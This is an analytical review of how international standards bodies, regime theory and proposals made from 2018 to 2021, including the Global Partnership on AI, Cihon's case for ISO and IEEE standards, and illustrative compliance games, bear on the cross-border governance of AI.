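# International Standards and Regime-Complex Analyses of AI Governance Before 2022, and How They Fared

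## What international standards, regimes and regime complexes are

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules, standards and institutions that states, companies and experts use to try to steer the technology across borders. The states and firms that build the most capable AI compete with one another, and no world government can order all of them to follow the same rules. Between 2018 and 2021, a small group of researchers asked how common rules could develop despite this.

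In *Standards for AI Governance*, Cihon (2019) described the worry that countries compete to attract the AI industry with incentives that speed up development, without tightening oversight to match. Cihon also pointed out that global governance does not require a global government, since trade rules, treaties and cooperation among private bodies already govern much of what states and firms do.

Peter Cihon wrote that report at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether one international body or many should govern AI. Matthijs Maas belonged to both the law faculty in Copenhagen and the Oxford centre, and Luke Kemp worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The 2019 report builds on how expert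 committees write technical standards, and the 2020 paper builds on a branch of political science that studies what scholars call regimes.

### Standards and the bodies that write them

An international standard is a written specification that experts agree on in a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It may set the dimensions of shipping containers so that ports everywhere can handle them, or describe how a company should manage information security. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it, but the main test of its quality, as Kerry noted in *Small Yards, Big Tents* (2024), is whether the market adopts it.

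Four bodies matter most for AI. ISO covers almost every field through more than 250 technical committees. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. In 1987 the two set up a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which had published some 3,000 standards by 2019, including the one for JPEG image files. Its subcommittee SC 42 (in full, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) writes the AI standards. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose Standards Association wrote the specifications for Ethernet and Wi-Fi. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has mostly kept to telecommunications, so Cihon left it aside.

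These bodies differ in who makes decisions. IEEE has its own members, while ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies that governments designate. Kerry observes that some of these national bodies are governmental and others are independent. For example, the Standardization Administration of China is a state agency, while the American National Standards Institute is a private nonprofit that heads an industry-led system. Each national body chooses which committees to take part in. Those that commit to a committee's work are its participating members, or P-members, and vote on its drafts.

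A new ISO standard begins as a proposal, and the national bodies in the relevant committee have three months to vote on it. A simple majority of the committee's participating members (P-members) must approve it, and at least five must actively support the work and nominate experts. A working group then writes a draft. The committee circulates this draft among its members and revises it until they agree on the technical content, though it can sometimes skip this step. The text then goes to every ISO member for 12 weeks of comment and voting. According to a Standards Norway guide, it passes if two-thirds of the committee's P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. The current rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives of 2026, keeps the same stages and for the first time gives ISO and IEC a single set of procedures.

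People in these bodies call the result consensus, but it can be far from unanimous. Suppose a committee has 30 P-members, all of whom vote on a draft, and ten other national bodies vote as well. The draft passes if at least 20 of the P-members approve it and no more than ten of the 40 voters oppose it, so a text can become an international standard even if ten countries vote against it. In practice, Cihon writes, small changes often produce a compromise first. Anyone who wants to change a draft generally has to give technical reasons. The process is still political, because good technical reasoning can support several versions of a standard, and some firms will gain more from one version than from another.

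Procedure also matters because the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status. The agreement's committee has set out six principles for deciding which standards count as international: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to development. ISO/IEC present their procedures as a way to safeguard these principles. A standard that one company or government wrote alone would have a hard time meeting them, however good its content.

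### Regimes

Political scientists use "regime" to mean an arrangement that shapes what states do without amounting to a government, rather than a country's rulers. *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982) gives the standard definition of a regime as a set of explicit or implicit principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which the expectations of states and other actors converge in one area of international relations.

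Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour that take the form of rights and obligations. Rules are specific requirements or prohibitions, and decision-making procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out joint choices. In world trade, the belief that open markets make countries richer is a principle, and the obligation to treat every member state as well as the most favoured one is a norm. A ceiling on a particular tariff is a rule, and a round of negotiations among the member states is a procedure.

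For Krasner, principles and norms are the defining features of a regime. States can change the rules and keep the regime, but if they abandon the norms, they have a different regime or none. A regime can also weaken while its norms remain in place, if practice becomes less consistent with them. Krasner's example is the protection of diplomats. Spies who pose as diplomats leave the norm unchallenged because they act in secret, but Iran's government challenged the norm itself when it approved the seizure of American diplomats. Krasner also distinguishes regimes from agreements, which are often one-off. A regime makes further agreements easier and depends on its members feeling some obligation beyond their short-term interest.

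Not everyone accepted that regimes have any effect. Susan Strange, in the same volume as Krasner's essay, objected that the term hides the interests and power relations that really drive events, and that such arrangements are easily upset when either of these shifts. Most of the other contributors took a middle position. They held that regimes can matter where states acting on their own calculations produce a result that is worse for all of them. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Regimes cannot help where states care only about their lead over rivals, because one side's gain is then always the other's loss. Robert Jervis pointed out that few regimes exist in military security, which is closer to that situation than most economic matters are. Competition over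 AI has elements of both situations, since rival states may share an interest in avoiding accidents and still want, above all, to be ahead.

### Regime complexes

Early studies mostly examined regimes one at a time. Raustiala and Victor (2004), in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, argued that this approach no longer suited a world with so many institutions. They studied the control of seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes. For most of history, people treated these as the common heritage of mankind, open to all. After biotechnology raised their value, companies wanted patents on the plants and drugs they developed, and countries rich in wild plants claimed those plants as national property.

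No single negotiation settled the matter. Raustiala and Victor counted five regimes with a hand in it:

- a 1961 convention on the rights of plant breeders
- the accords of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization
- an international network of crop research centres with large gene banks
- the WTO's agreement on intellectual property
- the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity

Raustiala and Victor used the term "regime complex" for an array of partly overlapping institutions that govern one issue and have no agreed ranking among them. Without a ranking, an agreement in one forum does not extend to the others or clearly override them. In such a complex, they expected states to use whichever body suited them best, a practice known as forum shopping. They also expected rules to contradict one another where regimes meet, and negotiators to cover the contradictions with broad wording and leave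 the details to be worked out in practice. Existing rules would also limit what any new regime could contain.

Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young tightened the definition in 2013, and *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance* (Orsini 2023) restates their version. They define a regime complex as a network of three or more regimes on a common subject, with overlapping memberships, that interact in ways people recognise as potentially problematic, whether or not the problems are managed well. Two overlapping treaties are therefore too few, and a dozen don't qualify if they never interfere with one another. Cihon and colleagues adopted this definition for AI. "Complex" here means a structure of linked parts, as in a complex of buildings, so a regime complex need not be complicated.

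A regime complex can also change form. Its institutions may start out with little structure between them, then compete over the same issues, divide the work, and in some cases become integrated, though Orsini stresses that many never get that far. Theorists at first expected powerful states to gain most from regime complexes, but later studies of environmental cases found more mixed results. In fisheries, the European Union and Russia are central to the network of bilateral agreements, while small states are central to the multilateral ones. In forest policy, non-governmental organisations that could afford to attend several bodies worked across them more skilfully than business groups did, but the cost of attending shuts out many groups that might otherwise benefit.

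### Centralised and fragmented governance

Some scholars disliked the term regime complex because it suggests more structure than they could see. In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) instead used the term fragmentation for a patchwork of institutions that differ in kind, in whether their constituents are public or private, in geographical reach and in subject. Cihon and colleagues defined it more briefly as a patchwork of bodies on one issue that differ in scope, membership and often rules. They put centralisation, the degree to which the governance of an issue lies under a single umbrella body, at the other end of the scale. Biermann and colleagues meant fragmentation as a neutral term and a matter of degree, since hardly any area of world politics is free of it. The chapter *Governance Fragmentation*, which reviewed a decade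 of research, similarly concluded that fragmentation is everywhere and varies between policy areas.

Trade governance is relatively centralised. WTO members share basic norms, and the organisation's agreements also cover related matters such as patents and technical standards. Centralisation is incomplete, though, because states also make regional and bilateral trade deals. Biermann and colleagues describe the founding of the WTO as a strategy against fragmentation.

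Environmental policy is near the other end. In 2009, more than 700 multilateral environmental agreements were in force, most of which had developed independently. A UN task force had urged closer cooperation among them a decade earlier. Some scholars wanted to go further and create a world environment organisation, while others dismissed the idea as tinkering and defended the existing variety.

Some of the areas these treaties cover are well ordered. The Vienna Convention of 1985 and its Montreal Protocol bring nearly everything states do about the ozone layer into one framework, which Biermann and colleagues call synergistic fragmentation. They class climate policy in 2009 as cooperative fragmentation because the United States had joined the main UN convention but not its Kyoto Protocol, and the institutions fitted together loosely without open conflict. Plant genetic resources are their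 example of conflictive fragmentation, because the biodiversity convention affirms states' rights over plants while the WTO's agreement strengthens private intellectual property rights. The number of institutions in an area may therefore matter less than whether their basic norms agree and whether the major states support the same ones.

Some scholars think having many institutions is an advantage. A polycentric system has many centres of decision that are formally independent but take account of one another. Its best-known advocate was the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. The idea dates from a 1961 debate about American metropolitan areas, where critics saw only chaos in the large number of small governments. When Ostrom and colleagues compared police forces, they never found a large department that provided direct services to citizens better than smaller ones in the same area. *Polycentric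 systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (Ostrom, 2010) argues that in climate policy, too, cities, states and regions can act before a global treaty exists, use local knowledge, and learn from one another's trial and error. Ostrom acknowledged that polluting activity can move to places with laxer rules, unqualified contractors can certify projects they do not understand, and those who do nothing still benefit from the efforts of others. The evidence from police forces and waterworks also comes from places under courts and a national government, whereas countries have no such authority above them. Ostrom still thought a climate treaty was necessary.

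## Proposals for a global AI institution, 2018 to 2021

Ostrom thought that cities, states and regions could make progress before the world agreed on a treaty. Most of the people who first proposed international institutions for AI were less willing to wait for global coordination. They saw ministries, companies, UN agencies and professional associations all starting work on AI at once, and concluded that these efforts needed a coordinator. They disagreed about how much power it needed and where it should sit.

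Chidambaram (2017) made the most sweeping proposal in *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence*, which called for one international regulator to cover every application of AI. Later proposals were more limited, at least to begin with.

### A new organisation or a UN regime

In 2018 Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar in New Zealand, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist in Kentucky, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organisation. Governments would found it, and officials, companies and academics would use it to discuss AI policy and develop standards. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) revised their case for it in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI's effects cross borders, but national lawmakers have little ability or willingness to control their rules' effects abroad. They expected that if each country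 legislated alone, the rules would conflict and be politically difficult to withdraw, so they wanted the organisation to start work before national policies diverged.

To decide how much authority the institution should have, they used the distinction between hard and soft law drawn by the scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. Law is hard when its rules are precise, bind those who accept them, and give a third party the authority to interpret and enforce them. It becomes softer as any of these features weakens. Hard law makes promises more credible, but it takes longer to negotiate, limits states' independence more and is harder to adapt to change.

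Erdélyi and Goldsmith accepted that AI would probably need powerful oversight and enforcement in the long run. States would have strong motives to cheat on rules that affected their relative power, and breaches would be difficult to detect without expertise that many countries lack. But governments are reluctant to give up control of anything that touches national security, and nobody could yet foresee which problems AI would cause. Erdélyi and Goldsmith therefore recommended starting informally, with a small administration in a neutral country that would issue only non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards.

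Erdélyi and Goldsmith had precedents for what might happen next. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gradually became the WTO, while the Basel Committee, through which banking supervisors coordinate their rules, became influential even though it stayed informal. Neither precedent shows whether states would accept enforcement over a technology they see as a source of military power, a question Erdélyi and Goldsmith left to future politics.

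By 2020 Erdélyi and Goldsmith no longer insisted on a new body, and thought one would be counterproductive if an existing forum could do the job. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, had opened an AI policy observatory. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, had begun to draft ethical standards. The OECD had a long record of setting standards but would need a way to represent countries outside its membership. UNESCO had a broad enough membership but seemed to have taken on a narrower task. Erdélyi and Goldsmith ruled out the G7 and the G20, both groups of large economies, because they deal with many other subjects and work best as quick, flexible forums.

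A more ambitious plan came from seven researchers at the Oxford and Cambridge centres, among them all three authors of the 2020 paper on centralisation. In July 2018 the UN Secretary-General had set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, with Melinda Gates and Jack Ma as its chairs. Kemp, Cihon and colleagues (2019), in *A Proposal for International AI Governance*, advised it to anchor AI governance in a dedicated UN regime. The regime could be a specialised agency like the World Health Organization, a related organisation like the WTO, or a subsidiary of the General Assembly like the UN Environment Programme. They suggested building it from these parts:

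- A coordinator would connect the AI rules already emerging in fields such as shipping and road traffic, and would start treaties on neglected issues. The model was the UN Environment Programme, which had helped bring about the 1985 ozone convention.
- An intergovernmental panel would measure and forecast AI progress, with a full assessment every three years and quicker ones on special issues.
- A research organisation with pooled government funding would build AI for public purposes and do basic research under the safest conditions possible.

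For voting, Kemp and colleagues looked to the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers have votes alongside governments. They also defined the subject very broadly, from biased algorithms and self-driving cars to a future system as capable as an average person at most cognitive tasks, which could do catastrophic damage through accident or misuse. They wanted one regime for near-term and later problems because decisions about the near-term ones would shape how the later ones developed. They did not explain in their short submission why the leading AI states would fund such a regime or obey it.

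The High-level Panel finished its work in June 2019. Its report became the basis for a Roadmap that the Secretary-General presented a year later, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. The Roadmap promised an advisory body on AI, which was far less than a regime, and the UN announced that body only in 2023. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) traces the scientific panel that the UN launched in 2025 back to that body.

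### Coordination without a regulator

Other authors doubted that a regulator could keep up with AI. In 2015, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the law professor Gary Marchant had suggested a new kind of coordinating body for emerging technologies in *Coordinating Technology Governance*. *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018) applied the idea to AI. Wallach and Marchant wrote that technology was speeding up while legislation, regulation and the courts were slowing down, and that many organisations had started to respond but worked separately, with no one coordinating them.

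Wallach and Marchant's governance coordinating committee would collect every significant programme for governing AI in one place, look for gaps and contradictions, warn of new problems and score existing efforts against their stated goals. It would also bring the interested parties together to negotiate solutions. One global committee, either within the UN or as a new non-governmental organisation, would work alongside national and regional ones. They wanted the global committee partly because people from Europe, North America, Japan and South Korea dominated the existing discussions, while China rivalled the United States in the technology and much of the world had hardly taken part.

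The committee would have no legal power and would favour soft law, such as professional codes and industry standards. Its obvious weakness was that it could not compel compliance, so Wallach and Marchant proposed indirect sanctions. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for deceiving consumers if it breaks its own public commitments. A court can treat a recognised standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Liability insurers had already required some nanotechnology firms to adopt risk management programmes as a condition of cover, and large buyers can refuse suppliers who lack a certificate. Journals and funding agencies can make compliance a condition of publication or funding.

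These sanctions are real, but they work unevenly. The Federal Trade Commission relies on American law and can act only against companies that have made a commitment. Insurers can influence only developers that need insurance, and a government laboratory may not. The committee would also depend on the goodwill of bodies that, as Wallach and Marchant recognised, might see it as a rival. They left open its funding, staffing and relationship to governments. As a first step, they proposed holding a Global Congress in a fairly neutral country to decide when developers could use algorithms that nobody can fully explain, what tests those algorithms must pass, and where nobody should use them.

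Wallach returned to the idea in 2020, proposing a much higher-ranking committee. Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach wrote *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* for the think-tank group that advised the G20 under Saudi Arabia's presidency. They wanted a permanent, chartered committee of heads of government and important non-state representatives, with co-chairs who would change every year. It would connect the G20's working groups with outside institutions, follow transparent procedures, monitor risks, and consult civil society and countries outside the G20. It would issue no new rules and have no direct power of enforcement, which they considered neither feasible nor desirable.

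The G20 proposal agreed with the 2020 analysis of central and scattered governance that scattered bodies are good at finding problems and local solutions. But it warned that governments increasingly wanted sovereignty over their own data and technology, and that without coordination at the top, this would end in digital nationalism and make the local efforts ineffective too. It favored the G20 for its influence over international policy. The G20 also includes China and Russia, which the G7 does not.

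Jelinek and colleagues acknowledged that the great powers might fear losing influence, that the G20's members resisted reform, and that large businesses might want to protect their privileged, informal access to the group. They hoped that middle-sized powers, which gain most from multilateral cooperation, would push the plan forward. As a fallback, they proposed a voluntary forum that would meet regularly and require no reform of the G20. By early 2021 the G20 had made no progress towards the committee.

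### From the International Panel on AI to the Global Partnership on AI

Governments tried one proposal, which was among the mildest. On 7 June 2018, Justin Trudeau of Canada and Emmanuel Macron of France announced a plan for an international study group on AI. According to *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Montreal research institute Mila, experts from government, industry and civil society would make the group the global reference on AI issues. That December, at a G7 conference, the two countries published a mandate for the group, now called the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate from the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel was to share research results and best practices and convene international initiatives.

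The panel's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments and helped establish a consensus on it. The AI panel would have had no power to make rules. Its membership was still uncertain, although France's digital minister expected G7 and EU countries to join, according to Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018). The following May, the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) reported that France was still working with Canada to recruit other countries, especially from the G7.

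The United States refused to support the panel because the Trump administration worried that even a step towards regulation might hold back innovation. Cihon and colleagues record that the panel failed at the G7 in 2019 and that negotiations moved to the OECD. Just over a year after the December announcement, the panel had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) but had not started work. Six of the G7 countries supported it and only the United States held out, according to a *Wired* article excerpted by the Social Science Research Council.

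The American government then changed its mind because it had come to see the partnership as a useful way to limit China's influence over the emerging rules for AI. GPAI began in June 2020 with 15 founding members, the EU and 14 countries. These included the whole G7 as well as India, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, but neither China nor Russia. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and GPAI based its work on the OECD's AI principles. Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain had joined by December, when Trudeau opened the first summit online with a warning about unchecked digital technology, as Darpan Magazine's *PM warns of dangers of unchecked AI* (2020) reported.

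GPAI never became an IPCC for AI. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Global AI governance* that even with its narrow membership, it had made little progress towards agreement on meaningful governance. In July 2024, GPAI and OECD members merged GPAI with the OECD's own work on AI and kept the GPAI name. By then the International AI Safety Report had taken over assessing the science for governments, and the UN's scientific panel later took up a similar task.

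The episode is discouraging for anyone who wants a strong global institution. The United States was asked only to join a panel that would collect research and give advice, not to accept a binding rule, yet its refusal helped to delay the start by a year and a half. The other six G7 members could in principle have gone ahead alone, but they did not launch the partnership until the United States had joined. American involvement also limited GPAI's reach, because the United States valued it partly as a counterweight to China. That made it an unlikely place for the two leading AI powers to work out common rules. Still, this is one case, and the obstacle was one administration's view of regulation. The same administration reversed its position when it saw a different use for the body, without any change in the balance of power.

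### The agreements governments reached

While these negotiations dragged on, governments had less trouble agreeing on principles. An OECD committee began discussing the need for them in 2016, the organisation convened an expert group in May 2018, and OECD members adopted the OECD AI Principles a year later. These were the first intergovernmental policy guidelines on AI, and they commit their supporters to trustworthy, human-centred AI. Argentina, Brazil, Peru, Ukraine and several other countries outside the OECD also signed up. In June 2019 the G20, including China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

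All 193 UNESCO member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, two years after commissioning it. The Recommendation was meant to guide them in writing their own laws. The United States did not take part in the vote because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not return until 2023.

Neither text is binding, and states that agreed on the wording still disagreed on policy. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness, which every G20 member supports. In the EU, applying it to facial recognition has involved bans, while China permits systems that recognise people's ethnicity in the name of social stability. They also found that fewer than a quarter of the states that adopted the UNESCO text had worked with the organisation to put its policy tools into practice, and the others faced no consequences.

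### Whether a regime was already forming

Other researchers surveyed existing institutions instead of designing new ones. Butcher and Beridze (2019), in *What is the State of Artificial Intelligence Governance Globally?*, covered companies, governments, research organisations and the UN, and judged the field unorganised and immature. Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotization*, examined international law on the uses of AI and robotics that affect global security. They found that much of the regulatory activity took place in bodies that each cover one domain. They considered this unsurprising, since the risks range from an unfair decision that causes financial distress to a nuclear war. Many of these bodies also coordinated with one another, within the UN system and beyond. On this evidence, the existence of many forums was a weaker argument for a new coordinator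 than the proposals had assumed.

A 2021 mapping of the field sorted eleven actors and initiatives by whether states led them and whether they worked through existing institutions or created new ones. Eight belonged to the existing system, including the G7, the G20, the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, the Council of Europe and the international standards bodies, which were counted as a single entry. The three new ones were GPAI, an American-led defence partnership, and the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had founded in 2016. Governments and international organisations evidently preferred to adapt existing institutions.

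The mapping described a fragmented landscape but found the first signs of consolidation in a young regime centred on the OECD. The OECD had no power to regulate, but others relied on its expertise, the G20 had taken up its principles, and GPAI had adopted them and placed its secretariat at the OECD. The standards bodies, the subject of Cihon's 2019 report, had similar influence because governments and companies used their work as a reference.

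If a regime requires expectations to converge on norms and rules, as Krasner held, this one was thin. Its members shared a vocabulary, but that did little to settle the dispute over facial recognition. The mapping itself raised the possibility that governments had let international organisations lead only while the work stayed abstract, and might take back control once it turned to binding rules. Three years later, Roberts and colleagues still saw only a weak regime complex. Some links had grown, with the G7's 2023 process on AI drawing on work from the OECD and GPAI, but most institutions worked separately. Like Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh, they thought working separately did little harm where the problems had little in common, as with autonomous weapons and technical standards for business. They considered it damaging where bodies were doing the same job, such as writing AI principles.

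## The 2019 case for using international standards bodies

The principles that governments had agreed on by 2021 gave AI developers little practical guidance. In 2019, Cihon had looked to organisations that routinely write detailed requirements, chiefly ISO, IEC and IEEE. He wrote mainly for AI researchers and the companies employing them, and argued that they could start at once through existing institutions.

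### The race to the bottom and what standards could do about it

The argument starts with the race to the bottom, the worry that countries competing for AI companies will let oversight lag behind. The possibility that companies could move abroad puts pressure on lawmakers, even if none move or threaten to. Cihon thought the resulting harm could range from biased systems to threats to human survival.

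Researchers rarely observe such races in practice, because policies and corporate investments change slowly. Cihon acknowledged this in a footnote, but thought the stakes in AI made such inertia less likely. He pointed to national strategies that proposed policy changes to encourage AI development. These are weak evidence that a race had begun, because a government can encourage an industry without relaxing its safety rules. But his case does not rest entirely on the race, since rival laboratories can distrust one another even if no government relaxes its rules.

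Cihon expected international standards to help partly through their content. A standard can describe how to make an AI system secure, explain its decisions, reduce bias or make it fail safely, and companies everywhere can adopt the same text. If enough companies did, money might also move away from opaque and unsafe methods.

Cihon also expected standards to build trust between competitors. Laboratories that keep their work private can't easily tell how careful their rivals are, but publishing everything could be dangerous once systems become more capable. A laboratory that credibly commits to a standard reveals something about its practices without revealing its results. Agreement on definitions and measurements can also prepare the way for agreement on limits. His example is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which led to the Montreal Protocol.

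The remaining benefit was efficiency. Common specifications lower trade barriers, spare companies from solving the same problem twice and let less specialised staff deploy AI systems. This efficiency could also make AI less safe, because cheaper deployment draws more money into research, and faster research may tempt rivals to cut corners. Cihon replied that standards work would speed up AI development whether or not safety-minded researchers took part, so they should take part and press for safety provisions. That is a good reason for a researcher to join a committee, but it doesn't show that standards as a whole make AI safer.

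### Why existing bodies

Cihon accepted that a specialised treaty body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might suit AI well, but left its design to others. Earlier research on global governance had found that people outside government achieve more when they work with states and within existing structures. Starting with ISO would not rule out a new agency, since the agency could take over the existing standards. The main treaty on safety at sea, for example, refers to ISO product standards.

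Experts also have more direct influence in a standards body than in most other forums. A UN group of governmental experts only gives advice, and a legislature may hear from a few specialists before it makes its own decision. A researcher on a standards committee helps write a text that companies and regulators may follow, without giving up research. The committees have long experience in settling technical disagreements, which matters in AI because experts dispute which findings are mature enough to standardise. Popular software such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already works as a kind of standard because so many AI developers use it, but the groups behind it have no experience of checking what its users do.

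In July 2019 Cihon restated the case in United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance*, and added that standards bodies were faster and had China's participation. He wrote that the OECD's privacy principles had taken nearly 40 years to gain real force, whereas a new standard is normally published within four years. The comparison is unfair to the OECD because it counts the time until the principles were enforced, but only the time until a standard is published. China's participation is a stronger point, because the Global Partnership on AI began the following year without China.

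### Four kinds of standard

Cihon sorted standards by whether firms have reason to follow them without being forced, and by what the standards apply to. Firms follow network standards voluntarily because each firm gains when others use them too. For example, a phone that can call every other phone is worth more than one that can call only its own model. Enforced standards protect outsiders from harm, but a firm gains by ignoring them unless someone checks compliance and rewards it or punishes violations. Either kind can be a product standard, which covers what a product must be or do, or a process standard, which covers how an organisation must work.

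| | Product standard | Process standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Network standard** | Wi-Fi connections (IEEE 802.11) | Quality management (ISO 9001) |
| **Enforced standard** | Paper from sustainable sources (Forest Stewardship Council) | Environmental management (ISO 14001) |

The enforced process standards also include a specification for industrial robots that work alongside people. Cihon twice gave its number as ISO/TS 15006, but the correct number is ISO/TS 15066 (ISO, *Robots and robotic devices*, 2016). ISO 15006 is an unrelated standard for the sounds and spoken messages that vehicles give their drivers (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2011).

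Some of the classifications are debatable. The robot specification sets safety requirements for the robot system as well as for the workplace, so it could also be classed as a product standard. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, is classed as a network standard because it spreads good practice that helps firms compete, but a firm with poor security also exposes its customers to harm. The typology is most useful for predicting how standards will spread. Network standards should spread with little outside effort, and most ISO, IEC and IEEE standards are network product standards. Enforced standards need regulators, large customers or the public to push for them.

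### The incentive problem in numbers

Cihon described the choice over a network standard as a coordination game and the choice over an enforced standard as a prisoner's dilemma. He gave no figures, so the numbers here are illustrative.

Two firms might each have to choose between two plug designs, with each earning 2 if the designs match and nothing if they don't. Once both have chosen the same design, neither gains by switching, so nobody needs to police them. They may still disagree about which design to use if one firm owns the patents on one of them, but both prefer matching on either design to a mismatch.

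Now suppose the standard is a safety measure. Complying costs a firm 3 and gives each of the two firms a benefit of 2, perhaps because it lowers the risk of an accident that would discredit the whole industry. If both comply, each receives 4 and pays 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one complies, it receives 2 and pays 3, for a net loss of 1, while the other receives 2 and pays nothing. The table lists firm A's result first.

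| | Firm B complies | Firm B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A complies** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Firm A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Firm A is better off by 1 if it defects, whatever firm B does. The same is true for firm B, so both defect and get nothing, although both would have gained if they had both complied.

A certificate can change this if it brings a benefit that only compliant firms receive, such as contracts from customers who require the certificate. Since defecting is worth 1 more than complying, a certificate worth more than 1 makes complying the better choice. If the certificate is worth 2 and the rival complies, a firm gets 3 by complying and 2 by defecting.

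This assumes that nobody can obtain a certificate dishonestly. Suppose a firm can skip the safety measure, claim the certificate anyway and lose it only if caught. If the certificate is worth 2 and the other firm complies, an honest firm still gets 3. A cheating firm gets 2 from its rival's compliance, plus the value of the certificate if it escapes detection. With a detection chance of one half, the certificate adds 1 on average, so the cheating firm also gets 3. Honesty is therefore the better choice only if the chance of catching the false claim and voiding the certificate is above one half. A fine of 2 on top of losing the certificate would lower that threshold to one quarter.

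An enforced standard therefore needs outsiders who value compliance and a reliable way to check it. Cihon listed several kinds of check. An independent auditor can certify the firm, or the firm can declare its own compliance and answer to a regulator if the claim is false. Inspections may be scheduled, or may follow a whistleblower's report or an accident. Real auditing is more complicated than the example, since the audited firm often pays the auditor.

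### How voluntary standards come to bind

International trade law gives governments a reason to use the same standards. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a country that regulates a product must base its technical rules on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly complete. It may depart from the standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to meet a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. A rule that pursues such an aim and follows the standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless someone shows otherwise. The duty to use international standards also covers old rules, so a new standard can open an existing law to challenge.

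Cihon acknowledged the agreement's limits. It does not oblige any country to regulate, and it covers products and their related processes but not basic research. It has also produced little litigation. Cihon cited WTO figures from 2015 showing some 25,000 notices of national measures and 473 concerns from other members, but only six disputes. Scholars also disagreed over whether the agreement applies to software with no physical form, which some would class as a service. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, still considered it unsettled whether AI fits the agreement.

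Governments have still used the agreement's procedures for AI. In 2021, the European Union notified the other members about its draft AI Act (Locks 2023). Notification lets other countries comment on a draft and, if bilateral talks are not enough, raise concerns in the agreement's committee. This may be more useful in practice than the threat of a lawsuit, but it doesn't make anyone adopt a standard.

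Cihon misread the agreement's clause on urgent problems of safety, health, the environment or national security. He wrote that it lets countries deviate from international standards when such problems arise, but it only lets a government skip the usual advance notice and consultation, provided that it informs the other members as soon as it adopts the rule. To depart from the standard itself, the government must rely on the exception for ineffective or inappropriate standards. That exception is broad, so the mistake may matter little in practice.

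International standards take effect more directly when national law refers to them. Cihon named Brazil, China, India, Singapore and South Korea among the countries whose regulations do this.

Governments are also large customers. The agreement on technical barriers does not cover what they buy, but the WTO has a separate, optional agreement on government procurement that encourages the use of international standards. EU law requires public buyers to draw on European or international standards where these exist. At the US Department of Defense, a project manager who chooses to use a standard cites it in the request for proposals, includes it in the contract, and judges the contractor's work against it. A supplier that wants the contract has little choice but to comply, though the manager decides how much of the standard applies. With one standard on the life cycle of engineered systems, for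 example, managers start by removing whatever does not fit the project.

Multinational companies can make similar demands of their suppliers, and they can also spread one country's rules abroad. If a large market requires a standard, a company may find it cheaper to follow that standard everywhere than to run several systems. It then has a reason to lobby other governments for the same rule, so that local competitors bear the same cost. Cihon's example is DuPont, which pressed for a global ban on ozone-depleting chemicals after the United States regulated them. He saw the EU's data protection law spreading in a similar way.

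Courts and insurers also put some pressure on companies to follow standards. Like Wallach and Marchant, Cihon noted that following a recognised standard can protect a company in a lawsuit and lower its insurance premiums.

### The record of earlier standards

Cihon cited ISO's 2017 figures as evidence that these routes work. That year, organisations in 159 countries held nearly 40,000 certificates for the information security standard, ISO/IEC 27001, and organisations in 171 countries held over 360,000 for the environmental management standard, ISO 14001.

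Both numbers had grown from a year earlier, when ISO (2017) counted 33,290 certificates for information security and 346,189 for environmental management. The real growth was probably faster than the change in these figures, because the counting method also changed. According to Woods, in *The value of ISO certification*, ISO had previously counted every site that a certificate covered, and from 2017 it counted each certificate only once.

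ISO 14001 matters more to the argument because it is enforced and expensive. The whole certification process can cost $100,000 or more for a single facility, yet firms have obtained hundreds of thousands of certificates. This shows that firms will pay a good deal for a better reputation, in this case mostly with environmental regulators. Middling firms that did not present themselves as especially green also adopted the standard.

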